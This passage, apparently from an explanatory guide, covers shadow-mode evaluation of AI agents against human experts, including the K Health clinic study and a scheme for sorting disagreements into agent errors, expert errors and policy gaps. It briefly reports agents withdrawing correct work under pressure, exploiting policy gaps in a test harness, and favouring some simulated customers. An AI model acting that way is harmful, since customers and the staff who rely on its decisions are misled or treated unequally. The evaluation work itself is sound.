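Reviewing every agreement would be expensive, but a random sample is enough if the shop weights it properly. Suppose the agent and the clerks agree on 900 of 1,000 cases. Adjudicators review all 100 disagreements and 100 of the agreements, so each reviewed agreement stands for nine cases. They find that the agent was wrong in 60 of the disagreements and five of the agreements:

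60 + (5 × 9) = 105 errors, or 10.5% of all cases

Without the sample of agreements, the shop would know of only 60 errors. If it had the sample but didn't weight the results, it would report 65 errors in 200 cases, or 32.5%. The estimate is still rough, because five errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 11% among the agreements, which means an overall error rate of about 8% to 16% for the agent.

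The same arithmetic works with more than two groups. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, had three experts review 40 of the 566 decisions in which agents had stopped without reaching a conclusion. It grouped the decisions by how the agent had stopped and how the benchmark had assessed the decision, then weighted each reviewed decision by the size of its group divided by the number reviewed from that group. A refund desk could use this method to review most of its large refunds and only a few of the small ones.

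Including agreed cases in a review is also a way to check the adjudicators. *Claw-Eval* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents, compared two automatic ways of judging an agent's run. Blinded reviewers examined all 27 cases that only one method had flagged, mixed with 100 cases on which the methods agreed, half flagged by both and half by neither. The reviewers confirmed most of the agreed verdicts. If they had rejected many, the instructions or the reviewers would have needed checking before anyone relied on their verdicts in the disputed cases. At the refund desk, adjudicators would have to score one choice at a time, because seeing two identical choices side by side would reveal that the case was an agreed one.

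### The Cedars-Sinai and K Health study

The most informative published review of this kind comes from Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online urgent-care clinic in California. Patients answer about 25 questions in an app, and an AI system built by K Health uses the answers and the patient's medical record to suggest diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, April 2025) compares the AI's suggestions with the physicians' final decisions in 461 visits from June and July 2024. This was not strictly shadow mode, because the physicians could see the suggestions if they scrolled down.

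A visit counted as an agreement only if the AI and the physician chose the same group of diagnoses, medication and dose, type of laboratory tests, and urgent and non-urgent referrals. One extra test made the whole visit a disagreement. They agreed on 262 visits (56.8%) and disagreed on 199.

Four experienced physicians reviewed all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the 262 agreements. Each agreement they reviewed therefore had a weight of 262 / 85 = 3.08. Two of the four examined each case separately, and gave the AI and the treating physician each a score on a four-point scale:

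- **Optimal:** for example, ordering a urine test and culture for a patient with repeated urinary infections.
- **Reasonable:** for example, ordering a bacterial culture for a sore throat that was unlikely to be bacterial.
- **Inadequate:** for example, prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection.
- **Potentially harmful:** for example, failing to send a patient with eye pain and a suspected foreign body to an emergency department.

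If the two adjudicators' scores for either side were more than one level apart, a third adjudicator joined them. The three discussed the case and tried to reach a consensus, though they didn't have to, and each recorded a final score. Each score was given a second weight, one half if the case had two adjudicators and one third if it had three, so that cases with three didn't count for more. A case took about 20 minutes. If that was the time each adjudicator needed, the first round alone took about 190 hours of their combined time.

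The table shows the weighted results as shares of all 461 visits.

| AI's score | Physician optimal | Physician reasonable | Physician inadequate | Physician potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimal** | 58.3% | 5.4% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| **Reasonable** | 2.7% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| **Inadequate** | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| **Potentially harmful** | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The adjudicators rated the AI higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician higher in 11.3%, and the two equally in 67.9%. They judged the AI's advice optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physician's decision optimal in 67.1%. Because the AI and physician agreed in 56.8% of visits but received equal ratings in 67.9%, at least a quarter of their disagreements must have ended in a tie. The agreement rate alone would therefore suggest a larger difference in quality than the adjudicators found.

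The table also shows that the AI's advice and the physician's decision were both inadequate in 3.2% of visits and both potentially harmful in 1.8%, or about eight visits. The physician's decision was potentially harmful in about two thirds of the visits in which the AI's advice was. These numbers are small, and the two bad choices in a visit may have differed. But if the AI and the physician made the same harmful choice, the agreement rate counted it as a success.

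### Where the AI and the physicians did better

Zeltzer and colleagues analysed the reasons for 111 disagreements in which the scores differed and at least one side was inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI did better in 71 of these and the physician in 40. The most common reason the AI did better, in 22.8% of the 111, was that the physician had omitted a useful test or treated the patient without enough justification. Physicians departed from guidelines in 16.3% and failed to make a necessary in-person referral in 15.2%. They overlooked a warning sign, such as eye pain in someone who wears contact lenses, in 4.4%.

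When the physician did better, the most common reason was that the AI had sent someone to an emergency department unnecessarily (8.0%). The AI also missed necessary in-person referrals (5.9%). The physician had information that the AI lacked when the patient's account changed or contradicted itself between the questionnaire and the video visit (6.2%), and when the AI's diagnosis did not fit what the physician could see on video (4.4%). Much of what falls in these last two groups is false disagreement, but it also shows a limit of a system that gives its advice before the consultation.

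The AI's lead varied by type of complaint. For urinary symptoms, the adjudicators rated the AI higher in 40.8% of visits and the physician higher in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, which accounted for most visits, the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%, and for vaginal symptoms the two were rated higher equally often. Urinary complaints made up only a fifth of the visits but produced about two thirds of the AI's net advantage. One of the study's examples of a physician's omission is failing to order urine tests for repeated infections, so a single habit among the clinic's 18 physicians may explain much of the result. A shop should check its own results for a similar pattern, because teaching the clerks one rule could erase most of an agent's lead.

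### How far to trust the result

The adjudicators knew which recommendations were the AI's, because its advice was structured and the physicians' notes were partly free text. Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. Rewriting both in one format might have solved the problem. The risk of bias mattered more than usual because K Health paid for the study and its employees extracted the data and conducted the adjudication. Shahriar, a physician, notes in a critique of the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, that eight of the study's authors worked for the company. Researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai led the interpretation with full independence, but the company's staff had helped to produce the scores they interpreted. Cedars-Sinai is also K Health's partner in a joint venture connected with the clinic.

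Shahriar's strongest objection concerns the third adjudicator, who was needed in 114 of the 199 disagreements because two experienced physicians had differed by at least two levels about a fairly simple complaint. The study reports a good average kappa of 0.76 between adjudicators, but this uses their final scores, and just over half of those came from the 114 cases, where the adjudicators scored after a discussion. The study does not report how often the three reached a consensus, or whether the discussions tended to favor the AI or the physicians. Publishing the scores from before the discussions would answer most of this objection.

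Physicians could scroll down to read the AI's advice, but nobody recorded which of them did. As in review mode, seeing the advice may have raised the agreement rate. Any physicians who used it to correct their own mistakes also reduced the AI's lead. The adjudicators judged the AI's advice after reading the transcript of the video visit, and this extra information probably put the AI at a disadvantage too.

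The study also left out harder cases. It covered only five groups of symptoms for which the AI had already proved accurate, and it excluded 133 visits (21% of those with complete records) in which the AI had withheld its full recommendations because it was unsure whether the patient needed emergency care. If each of those visits counted as a disagreement, the agreement rate would fall to about 44%. Withholding advice may well have been the right decision in many of them, but the published comparison doesn't count these visits for or against the AI. The researchers also did not follow the patients, so "better" means better in the adjudicators' opinion.

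The study indicates that, for common complaints, this AI's advice was probably about as good as the physicians' decisions and followed guidelines on tests more closely. It can't establish the size of the AI's lead, because the people who scored both knew which came from the AI.

### A blinded review in home-care scheduling

A smaller study from October 2026 did hide the source. When a home-care agency needs to cover a shift, it may have hundreds of caregivers to choose from. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes an agent that decides, for each caregiver, whether to ask them about the shift. The agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. To cut costs, Wang trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, on about 11,600 of the agent's recorded decisions and replayed 880 others through it. The two models agreed on 803 of the 880 (91.3%).

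A professional scheduler then judged 192 cases without knowing which model had made which decision. The cases consisted of all 77 disagreements, 49 of the 235 cases where both models had rejected the caregiver, and 66 of the 568 where both had approved. In the disagreements, the scheduler sided with the smaller model 48 times and the production model 29 times. With the sample weighted to represent all 880 cases, the smaller model was right in 88.8% of cases and the production model in 86.6%.

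By these figures, a review of only the disagreements would have missed an estimated 70% of the smaller model's errors. For the accuracy to be that low, both models must have been wrong, in the scheduler's view, in about 70 of the 803 cases on which they agreed. The smaller model was wrong in another 29 cases on which they disagreed. If Wang had assumed that every agreement was correct, the smaller model's accuracy would have appeared to be 96.7%. Two models are especially likely to make the same errors when one learned from the other, so the proportion missed may be lower for an agent and a clerk. The estimate also rests on only 115 reviewed agreements.

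The review also found a difference between the models that did not appear in their own records. By the scheduler's judgement, the smaller model wrongly excluded 2.4% of suitable caregivers, compared with 9.8% for the production model. But the smaller model also approved 27.3% of unsuitable caregivers, compared with 19.9% for the production model. An agency most concerned about sending an unsuitable caregiver into a client's home might therefore prefer the production model, even though it was less accurate.

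Some of the 77 disagreements may have been due to random variation in the model's answers. When Wang re-ran the production model on 150 of its own recorded prompts, it gave the same answer only 72.7% of the time. Before paying an adjudicator to review a disagreement, a team can run the agent on the case several more times. If the answer keeps changing, the inconsistency is itself a finding, and no single answer represents what the agent would have done.

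Wang's study is better blinded than the one at Cedars-Sinai but provides less evidence about how an agent compares with experienced staff. It compared two models with each other, and the scheduler judged the cases only afterwards, for the review. Because there was only one scheduler, we can't tell how often another would have agreed, and Wang notes that people generally approve fewer caregivers than the models do, even when all of them are suitable. The 48 to 29 result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.040). That calculation treats the 77 cases as independent, although some came from the same agency or concerned the same shift, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

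## How is a disagreement sorted into an error, a policy gap or a legitimate alternative?

An adjudicator's scores show which choice was better, but not what the shop should change. If the agent refuses a refund that the clerk grants, the shop may need to correct the agent, talk to the clerk or add a sentence to the returns policy. To choose the right remedy, the shop has to know why the agent and the clerk differed.

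### The order of the questions

Adjudicators can sort each disagreement in five steps:

1. Rule out a false disagreement. Check that the agent and the clerk had the same information, that the matching rule did not create the mismatch, and that no tool or replay failed.
2. Ask whether the policy clearly covers the case. If it doesn't, and the disagreement turns on the unclear point, record a policy gap.
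3. If the policy is clear, check both choices against it. Record an agent error, an expert error or both for any choice that breaks it.
4. If both choices comply, ask independent experts whether they would accept each one. If they accept both, record a legitimate alternative. If they reject one, the policy allows something that experienced staff would not do, so record a policy gap.
5. Rate how serious the consequences would have been, whatever the label.

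The check for false disagreements comes first because a broken test can look like a judgement by the agent. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined runs of an updated version of the τ-bench airline tasks. In one task, the agent had to decide whether a passenger on a delayed flight should get a compensation certificate. Kimi K2 Thinking issued none in any of its four runs, which looked like a strict reading of the policy. But three runs had ended after repeated tool errors and one because of missing data, all before the model had considered compensation.

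A failed tool call can still be the agent's fault, however. The disagreement is false if the courier's system was down, but it counts as an agent error if the agent kept sending the system a malformed request. The checklist in *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, includes questions that separate network faults and blocked logins from mistakes in the agent's reasoning or tool calls.

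The expert's side of the comparison can also be faulty. In a benchmark, the answer key takes the clerk's place. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. At the refund desk, the examples in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* would get different labels. A task that asks for changes to flights on past dates produces a false disagreement, because nobody could do what the customer wants. An answer key that includes a cancellation the policy forbids is equivalent to an expert error.

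The second step is harder than it sounds because a policy can be clear without requiring one particular answer. "Staff may repair or refund a faulty item" covers a broken kettle but leaves the choice to the clerk. In a policy gap, nobody has decided what should happen. The policy's owner can usually tell the adjudicators whether the choice was left open on purpose or the case was never considered.

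Adjudicators also need the whole policy, including any guidance and examples that staff use. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) had a language model audit 37,286 moderation decisions from one large Reddit forum against three versions of the forum's rules. The model found that the rules could also support the opposite decision in 18.2% of cases when it was given only the headings, and in 7.4% when it was given the full text, including exceptions and worked examples. An adjudicator who works from a summary will therefore record policy gaps where the full text already gives an answer.

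An agent can make an error even where the policy is unclear. Cao attributes a failure to the policy only if the agent relied on a specific clause, the clause is ambiguous or silent, and a competent person could defend the same decision. One airline task shows why the first condition matters. A passenger on a delayed business-class flight falsely claims to be a Gold member. Her ticket may entitle her to compensation anyway, but the policy is unclear because she has not asked to change or cancel her booking. Mistral Large 3 offered compensation in two of four runs, both times after believing her claim. Someone could defend the offer, but the agent made it without checking her membership in the customer record. An adjudicator should record both an agent error and a policy gap.

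### Four refund cases

Suppose the shop's returns policy has four rules. Customers can return an unused item within 30 days for a refund. If an item develops a fault within a year, staff may repair it or refund it. A refund covers the price the customer paid. For a faulty item, the refund also includes delivery.

| Case | Clerk | Agent | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused toaster, returned after 45 days | Refunds it | Refuses | Expert error |
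| Headphones worn once, returned after 10 days | Refunds them | Refuses | Policy gap |
| Kettle that fails after 40 days | Refunds it | Offers a repair | Legitimate alternative |
| Faulty lamp from an order of three items | Refunds €19.95 | Refunds €21.65 | Policy gap and agent error |

In the toaster case, the clerk and the agent had the same record and the 30-day limit is clear, so the clerk broke the policy and the agent followed it. Before recording an expert error, the adjudicators should ask whether other clerks do the same. If most of them routinely accept returns two weeks late and the manager knows it, the written rule no longer describes how the shop works, and the disagreement is a policy gap. Here the other clerks say they would have refused the return, so the adjudicators record an expert error.

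In the headphones case, the clerk took "unused" to mean clean and undamaged, while the agent took it to mean never worn. The policy does not define the word. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) presents 40 simulated return requests built around ambiguities in Amazon's return policy, including the meaning of "unused". When two people listed the outcomes they considered plausible for ten of the requests, they disagreed substantially. If adjudicators can't agree on which choices the policy allows, they should treat this as evidence of a policy gap rather than settle the matter by voting.

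The policy clearly allows either choice for the kettle. Two clerks who had no part in the case review both choices blind and say they would accept either from a colleague. The repair is therefore a legitimate alternative.

The disagreement over the lamp fits two categories. The lamp's list price was €20, but the customer paid €15 in a sale, and delivery of the whole order cost €4.95. The clerk refunded €15 and all of the delivery charge. The agent refunded the €20 list price and a third of the delivery charge, €1.65, because only one of the three items was faulty. The policy doesn't specify how to divide a delivery charge, so that difference is a policy gap. It does require refunding the price paid, so the extra €5 for the lamp is an agent error. The two differences partly cancel out, so the totals are only €1.70 apart. A matching rule with a tolerance of €2 would have counted this case as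 an agreement.

Cao's airline runs include a real example of this kind. The policy offers $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", which leaves unclear whether a passenger who changes nothing can receive the money. In one task with three passengers, the answer key awarded $150 without any change to the booking. Mistral Large 3 also made no change, but issued only $50. Paying without a change was a defensible interpretation of the clause, but the amount was wrong under any reading.

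The simplest way to handle such cases is to label each part of the decision separately. The shop should count the lamp as a case with an agent error, because a gap in one rule doesn't lessen the agent's mistake about another.

### VariErr: asking people to judge their own reasons

The clearest precedent for separating mistakes from acceptable differences is *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a language research study of a task in which people read a short text and decide whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The study used 500 items from a collection in which earlier annotators had given different answers.

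Four annotators labelled every item, giving more than one label if they thought several were right, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, each of them saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still endorsed their own explanation. They counted every other label as valid, even if an item ended up with two or three.

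By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. The items still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each, so much of the original disagreement was not a mistake. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels and explanations that the annotators who wrote them had rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of this rise comes from the method, because removing answers that colleagues reject makes the remaining ones more alike, regardless of who was right.

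The annotators accepted 89% of their own explanations, and a majority of their colleagues accepted 83%. The two tests sometimes give different results. In one example, the text says that newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement to be checked against it is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction, then rejected their own explanation in the second round, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. VariErr records the label as an error because it goes by the annotator's own verdict, whereas a vote among colleagues would have made the label valid.

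The author's second thoughts are an imperfect guide. An annotator who has just read three colleagues' explanations may give way to them without having made a mistake. People also overlook their own errors. Of the rejected explanations for "neither", 60% were rejected only by colleagues, not by their authors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which re-analyses the data, points out that the two rounds allow separate estimates of how difficult an item is and how annotators consistently differ. A shop that repeats the exercise could use this to tell a difficult claim from a lenient clerk.

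A refund desk can copy most of the method. Clerks write a one-line reason for each decision, and weeks later they judge that reason and the agent's with the names removed. A clerk who misread a date will often notice the mistake in this second round. Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect their method to work for other tasks but tested it only on this one, which involved no policy or customers. Checking whether a reason makes sense is also a weaker test than checking whether the policy allows it, so the second round can replace the experts' verdict in step 4 but not the policy check before it.

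The shop shouldn't let the agent judge its own reasons in this way. When Mao and colleagues wrongly blamed agents for later problems, the worst of 14 models damaged correct work in 60% of its runs. A neutral request to reconsider puts less pressure on an agent than an accusation, but the agent may still withdraw a decision only because it was asked to reconsider.

### RADPEER: grading a colleague's mistake

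In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, radiologists grade one another's readings of medical images. By 2017, more than 18,000 radiologists in over 1,100 groups were taking part, according to the *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates* (2017). A reviewer who agrees with the original reading scores it 1. Otherwise, the reviewer judges whether a radiologist should usually have got it right and whether the difference was likely to matter to the patient. The examples below come from the college's *RADPEER User Instructions*.

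| | Unlikely to matter | Likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Understandable miss** | 2a: a small ligament tear in the knee | 2b: a subtle early lung cancer, visible in retrospect |
| **Should be right most of the time** | 3a: a 2 cm bone cyst on a knee scan | 3b: a small bleed beside the brain |

The software holds back every case scored 2b or higher until a committee or the head of the group has reviewed it. The American College of Radiology's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* also has codes for the cause, which separate a failure to see something from a failure to interpret or communicate it.

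RADPEER measures something different from the three-way sort. An "understandable miss" is a mistake that a competent colleague might also have made, so it differs from a legitimate alternative, which involves no mistake. For example, an agent that overlooks a badly worded note about a customer's allergy has made an understandable error that the shop still needs to fix.

Radiologists also apply the scale inconsistently. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialists graded the same 25 anonymized cases, each with a description of the discrepancy. Their kappa was 0.11, and it rose only to 0.20 when the researchers merged the scores into two groups. In 20 of the 25 cases, the specialists disagreed about whether there had been a discrepancy at all. They used an older, four-level version of the scale. Every case came from a file of known discrepancies,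 so the kappa is probably lower than it would be on a normal mix of cases. Health Imaging quotes the researchers' conclusion that the scoring system has "little worth". This is a fair warning against ranking radiologists by one reviewer's scores, but it doesn't rule out sending the serious cases to a committee.

### Rating severity

RADPEER's most useful feature here is its separate rating for consequences. The shop can use the label to decide what to repair and the severity rating to decide how soon. Policy gaps need a severity rating too, because a gap about delivery charges costs a few euros, while a gap about who may change a customer's address could let a thief collect her parcels.

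Some schemes use one label for both whether a person might reasonably make an error and whether the error matters. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, reviewers checked data that a model had extracted from research papers, recording the type of each error and, separately, whether it was acceptable. An error was acceptable if a human reviewer might reasonably make it and it left the meaning of the study unchanged. An error can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, a tired clerk might confuse two customers with the same name and send a refund to the wrong one.

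People often disagree on fine-grained ratings. In Borkakoty and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators scoring conversations on five-point scales gave the same score only 23% of the time, though they were within one point 72% of the time. Using fewer levels doesn't guarantee agreement. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compares a model's and a person's ratings of the sensitivity of 60 office tasks on a three-level scale. The ratings matched in only 60% of cases, and the tasks the model rated "medium" were spread almost evenly across the person's three levels.

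Severity levels should work better if they are defined by facts rather than adjectives. The shop could call a mistake serious if it would have sent money or personal data to the wrong person, or caused a loss of more than €100 that nobody could recover. A mistake could be minor if it would have cost less than €10 and a later correction would have fixed it, and moderate if it falls in between. The mistake about the lamp is minor by this definition. The adjudicator should rate the choice's expected consequences without knowing the outcome.

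### How consistently can people sort disagreements?

No study seems to have tested how consistently adjudicators apply the three-way scheme or whether it leads to better decisions about agents. The evidence comes from schemes that share some of its categories.

In the largest study, O'Herlihy and Català had a language model audit 6,760 cases in which an automatic moderator and Reddit's human moderators disagreed. It found no support in the rules for the automatic moderator's decision in 1,311 cases (19.4%), and at least a plausible basis for it in the other 5,449 (80.6%). The audit checked only whether the rules could support the automatic decision, not whether the human moderator had made a mistake. The 80.6% therefore mixes expert errors, unwritten rules that moderators follow and legitimate alternatives, which call for different responses.

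The auditing model also needs more checking than it received. Its verdicts on 30 cases correlated at 0.66 with the ratings of 121 people. In another test, the researchers ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 cases, half of them chosen because its verdict had been unstable. In 44 of the cases, neither "defensible" nor "indefensible" reached 90% of its verdicts.

In two smaller studies, a person sorted the disagreements. Noyan compared a model's and a person's decisions about which permissions an agent needed for a task, and found that they disagreed on 20 of 688. A review found the person wrong in ten, the model wrong in eight and two cases ambiguous, but the reviewer was the same person who had supplied the human answers, and had read the model's justification before ruling. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, an expert re-examined 85 disagreements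 between human reviewers and GPT-5-mini about flaws in published studies, and sided with the humans in 40, with the model in 26 and with a position between them in 19.

Neither side was clearly wrong in 10% of disagreements in one study and 22% in the other, and the share could be as high as 81% on Reddit. Some of this range reflects the type of work, since whether a task needs database access has a clearer answer than whether a joke breaks a forum's rules. Much of it probably reflects how broadly each scheme defines "defensible". An organization can't assume that its own figure will be close to any of these.

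The most encouraging evidence covers only one boundary. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, a psychiatrist sorted mismatches between models and clinicians into definite errors and cases where the transcript was too sparse or unclear to decide. An independent reviewer also sorted 150 of the mismatches, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.82. Before relying on its definitions, the team had refined them together and discussed selected cases in meetings. A refund desk could have two adjudicators sort 50 disagreements separately, then rewrite any definitions they applied differently. It should test the revised definitions on new cases, because the adjudicators will remember the first 50.

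### What each label should lead to

| Label | What the shop does | How the case counts |
|---|---|---|
| False disagreement | Repairs the test and reruns the case | Left out until the rerun |
| Agent error | Finds the cause, fixes the agent and keeps the case for testing later versions | Against the agent |
| Expert error | Puts the customer's case right and corrects the misunderstanding | Not against the agent, if its own choice complied |
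| Policy gap | Asks the policy's owner for a ruling and has the agent escalate similar cases until then | Separately |
| Legitimate alternative | Records which option each side chose | As acceptable, but not as agreement |

Expert errors are the most urgent to fix, though they are easy to neglect in a test of an agent. Only the clerk's decisions took effect during the test, so the agent's mistakes harmed nobody, but if the clerk wrongly refused a refund, the customer is still without her money.

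The shop should publish the original agreement rate next to the sorted results. Adjudicators should also run the policy check on the sampled agreements. In O'Herlihy and Català's data, about 6% of decisions matched the human moderator's but had no support in the rules, according to the auditing model.

### Can "legitimate alternative" become a place to hide errors?

The people who built the agent will be glad to call a mismatch a legitimate alternative, and a tired adjudicator may do so to avoid an argument. RADPEER scores give some reason to worry about this. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (2013) cites figures from a single institution where the share of cases scored as an understandable miss ranged from 0% to 7.3% between individual radiologists. The mix of cases may explain part of that range, but personal habit probably explains some of it too.

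A bad decision can also pass review because the reason given for it is persuasive. O'Herlihy and Català planted 77 decisions that rested on invented grounds, and their automatic checks caught 54. The 23 they missed tended to cite a real rule and stretch its meaning, as would a bad decision that could be mistaken for a legitimate alternative.

The "legitimate alternative" label should require more proof than the others. The adjudicator should name the policy clause that allows the choice before giving a verdict, and two experts should independently accept the choice without knowing who made it. If they disagree, the case stays unresolved. The coordinator can also plant known errors in the same format and count how many receive the label. The coordinator can compare adjudicators too, because one who finds legitimate alternatives in 40% of randomly assigned disagreements is using a different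 standard from one who finds them in 10%.

Even then, adjudicators will record some errors as legitimate alternatives. Suppose they review 100 disagreements from 1,000 cases and record 30 agent errors and 25 legitimate alternatives. The agent's known errors come to 3% of cases if every alternative is genuine and 5.5% if none is. If the shop would extend the agent's authority at 3% but not at 5.5%, it needs a second group of experts to review those 25 cases before it decides.

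### Can acceptable choices add up to an unacceptable change?

Sorting disagreements one at a time cannot reveal a pattern across them. Suppose a shop's policy lets clerks either refund or repair faulty items, and they refund 100 of 200 items and repair the rest. In 34 cases, the agent proposes a refund where the clerk chose a repair, and in 6 cases it does the reverse. Independent experts accept all 40 proposals as legitimate alternatives. Yet the agent would have refunded 128 items instead of 100, raising the refund rate from 50% to 64%. If a refund costs the shop €25 more than a repair and there are 1,000 such cases a month, this unapproved change would cost an extra €3,500 a month.

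A single agent applies the same leaning to every case it handles, whereas a lenient clerk handles only her own cases and a stricter colleague partly offsets her. In Borkakoty and colleagues' simulations, a model agreed with itself across repeated attempts more than it agreed with other models, which suggests that each had its own way of resolving the policy's ambiguities. The agent in Anthropic's trial was similarly consistent when nobody had assigned it a side.

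A leaning can also favour some customers over others. Borkakoty and colleagues gave their simulated customers different personalities and designed the requests so that personality did not affect which outcomes were plausible. Extraverted and neurotic customers still got more favourable results than agreeable ones. A shop could therefore defend each decision separately and still treat agreeable customers worse overall. Models played both the customers and the agents, so the effect may be smaller or absent with real customers.

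The remedy is to count the legitimate alternatives in each direction as well as in total. If the agent and the clerks differed only at random, the 40 cases would split roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 34 to 6 would occur less than once in 100,000 times. The shop can make the same comparison for the total amount refunded, for different groups of customers and for each new version of the agent.

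Once a leaning is clear, the policy's owner has to decide whether the shop wants it. The owner may be happy with more refunds, since they save customers a three-week wait. Otherwise, the owner can add a default to the policy, such as repairing any item worth more than €50, or a limit on the monthly refund rate. A default turns some future legitimate alternatives into errors, which adjudicators can sort with much less argument.

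## When does a disagreement show that the policy is at fault?

The agent usually has only the written policy, while the clerk can also draw on her training, her colleagues and recent instructions from her manager. If the text is incomplete or out of date, the two can reach different decisions without either making a mistake. The policy's owner needs to know what is wrong with the text to prevent the next such disagreement.

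### Five kinds of policy gap

Suppose the shop's full returns policy is much longer than the four rules in the earlier cases. It could fail in five ways:

| Kind of gap | What the policy contains | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing about gifts | Gives store credit to the person who received the toaster | Refunds the buyer's card |
| Ambiguous | A limit of "30 days", with no starting point | Counts from delivery and grants the refund | Counts from the order and refuses |
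| Contradictory | One rule that all sales from the bargain page are final, and another that staff may repair or refund any faulty item | Refunds a faulty radio from the bargain page | Refuses |
| Outdated | An instruction to send kettles to a workshop that closed in June | Refunds the kettle | Books a repair |
| Overridden by unwritten practice | A 30-day limit | Accepts a Christmas present after 45 days, as all the clerks do | Refuses |

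Cao audited the airline and shop policies behind the updated τ-bench tasks and found 17 gaps. Silence was the most common kind, with ten gaps where the policy didn't cover a whole situation or a borderline case. Four involved an undefined term or an unstated assumption, and three came from rules that are clear separately but not in combination. For example, a passenger with the cheapest ticket can't change her flight but can pay for a better cabin, and the policy doesn't specify whether she may change the flight after upgrading. Cao classed none of the 17 as a plain contradiction. The audit could not have found unwritten practice, because a benchmark has no staff.

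*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes agents that help run recommender systems, which choose the products that customers see, at the Chinese technology company Tencent. When a training job fails, a model diagnoses the fault and drafts new settings, which an operator approves or rejects. The agents had 29 instruction files with almost 9,000 lines in total and a database of 400 known pitfalls. Operators still made decisions for reasons that appeared in neither, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. Some of the model's diagnoses also made sense on their own but broke business rules that the agent could not see. The paper gives no counts or individual cases, so we can't tell from it how often this happened.

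The Tencent examples could be policy gaps or false disagreements. If a clerk delays an exchange because she knows that new stock arrives on Monday, the disagreement is false because the agent lacks that fact, and the shop can fix this by adding the delivery date to the record. If the clerks always wait a week for new stock before they offer a refund, they are following an unwritten rule, and somebody has to add it to the policy.

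Ao and colleagues also found an outdated entry in a configuration table, which listed a weight that affected each product's ranking. For one product, the listed weight was 67 times the weight in effect, because a separate system was changing it. An agent could have read the table correctly and still given bad advice.

### Three tests for a gap

The most direct test of whether the policy is at fault is to give the case to more clerks. Three are too few to settle a single case, because if each clerk misapplies a clear rule 10% of the time, independently of the others, three clerks will disagree on 27% of cases. Ten clerks would split 6 to 4 or more evenly only about 1% of the time, so such a split is hard to blame on carelessness. The shop doesn't need ten clerks for every case, because it can pool several cases that depend on the same clause.

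In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a policy permits each case and whether it prohibits it. They combine the answers into a score of 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the average judgement that the policy permits the case. A person who answers no to both counts as half. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly, and the average over all cases measures how ambiguous the policy is. A shop would learn more by keeping the two answers separate. If most clerks answer no to both, the policy probably doesn't cover the case. If they answer yes to both, it probably contradicts itself. If some answer only "permits" and others only "prohibits", the wording is ambiguous.

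Running several models on the same case and text costs much less than asking ten clerks. The shop can also ask the clerk and the agent which clause supports each choice. Together, the three tests tend to produce different patterns for different causes:

| Cause | Other clerks | Other models, given only the text | Who can cite a clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Often split | Often split | Neither side |
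| Ambiguity | Split | Split | Both sides, and it is the same clause |
| Contradiction | Split | Split | Both sides, but different clauses |
| Outdated rule or unwritten practice | Side with the clerk | Side with the agent | Only the agent |
| Agent error | Side with the clerk | Mostly side with the clerk | Only the clerk |
| Expert error | Mostly side with the agent | Mostly side with the agent | Only the agent |

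Disagreement between models can't reveal an unwritten practice, because none of the models has information about it. Evaluators can't tell an unwritten practice from an expert error until other clerks decide the same case.

A cited clause is weak evidence by itself, since a model can often find support for either side. In one of Cao's airline tasks, GPT-5 read a list of conditions as limits on cancelling a booking in one run, and as limits only on the refund in another. Such inconsistency is a useful clue that the policy has a gap, because across Cao's runs, a model's results on the same task varied about 1.6 times as much when such a gap affected the task.

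The shop can also look for gaps before it has any disagreements. Cao asked whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with borderline cases, and combined clearly with other clauses, and whether it relied on an unstated assumption. Cao found all 17 gaps this way before looking at any runs, and the agents' failures later confirmed only five. A shadow test likewise reveals only the gaps that its cases reach.

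A shadow test can also make a harmless gap in the policy look serious. If the test blocks the agent's first change and replies "ok" to everything, the agent may go on to exploit the gap with actions that the real system would have rejected. In Cao's audit, the shop policy had two gaps, but neither affected any task because the order system rejected the actions that would have exploited them.

### What splits between models can show

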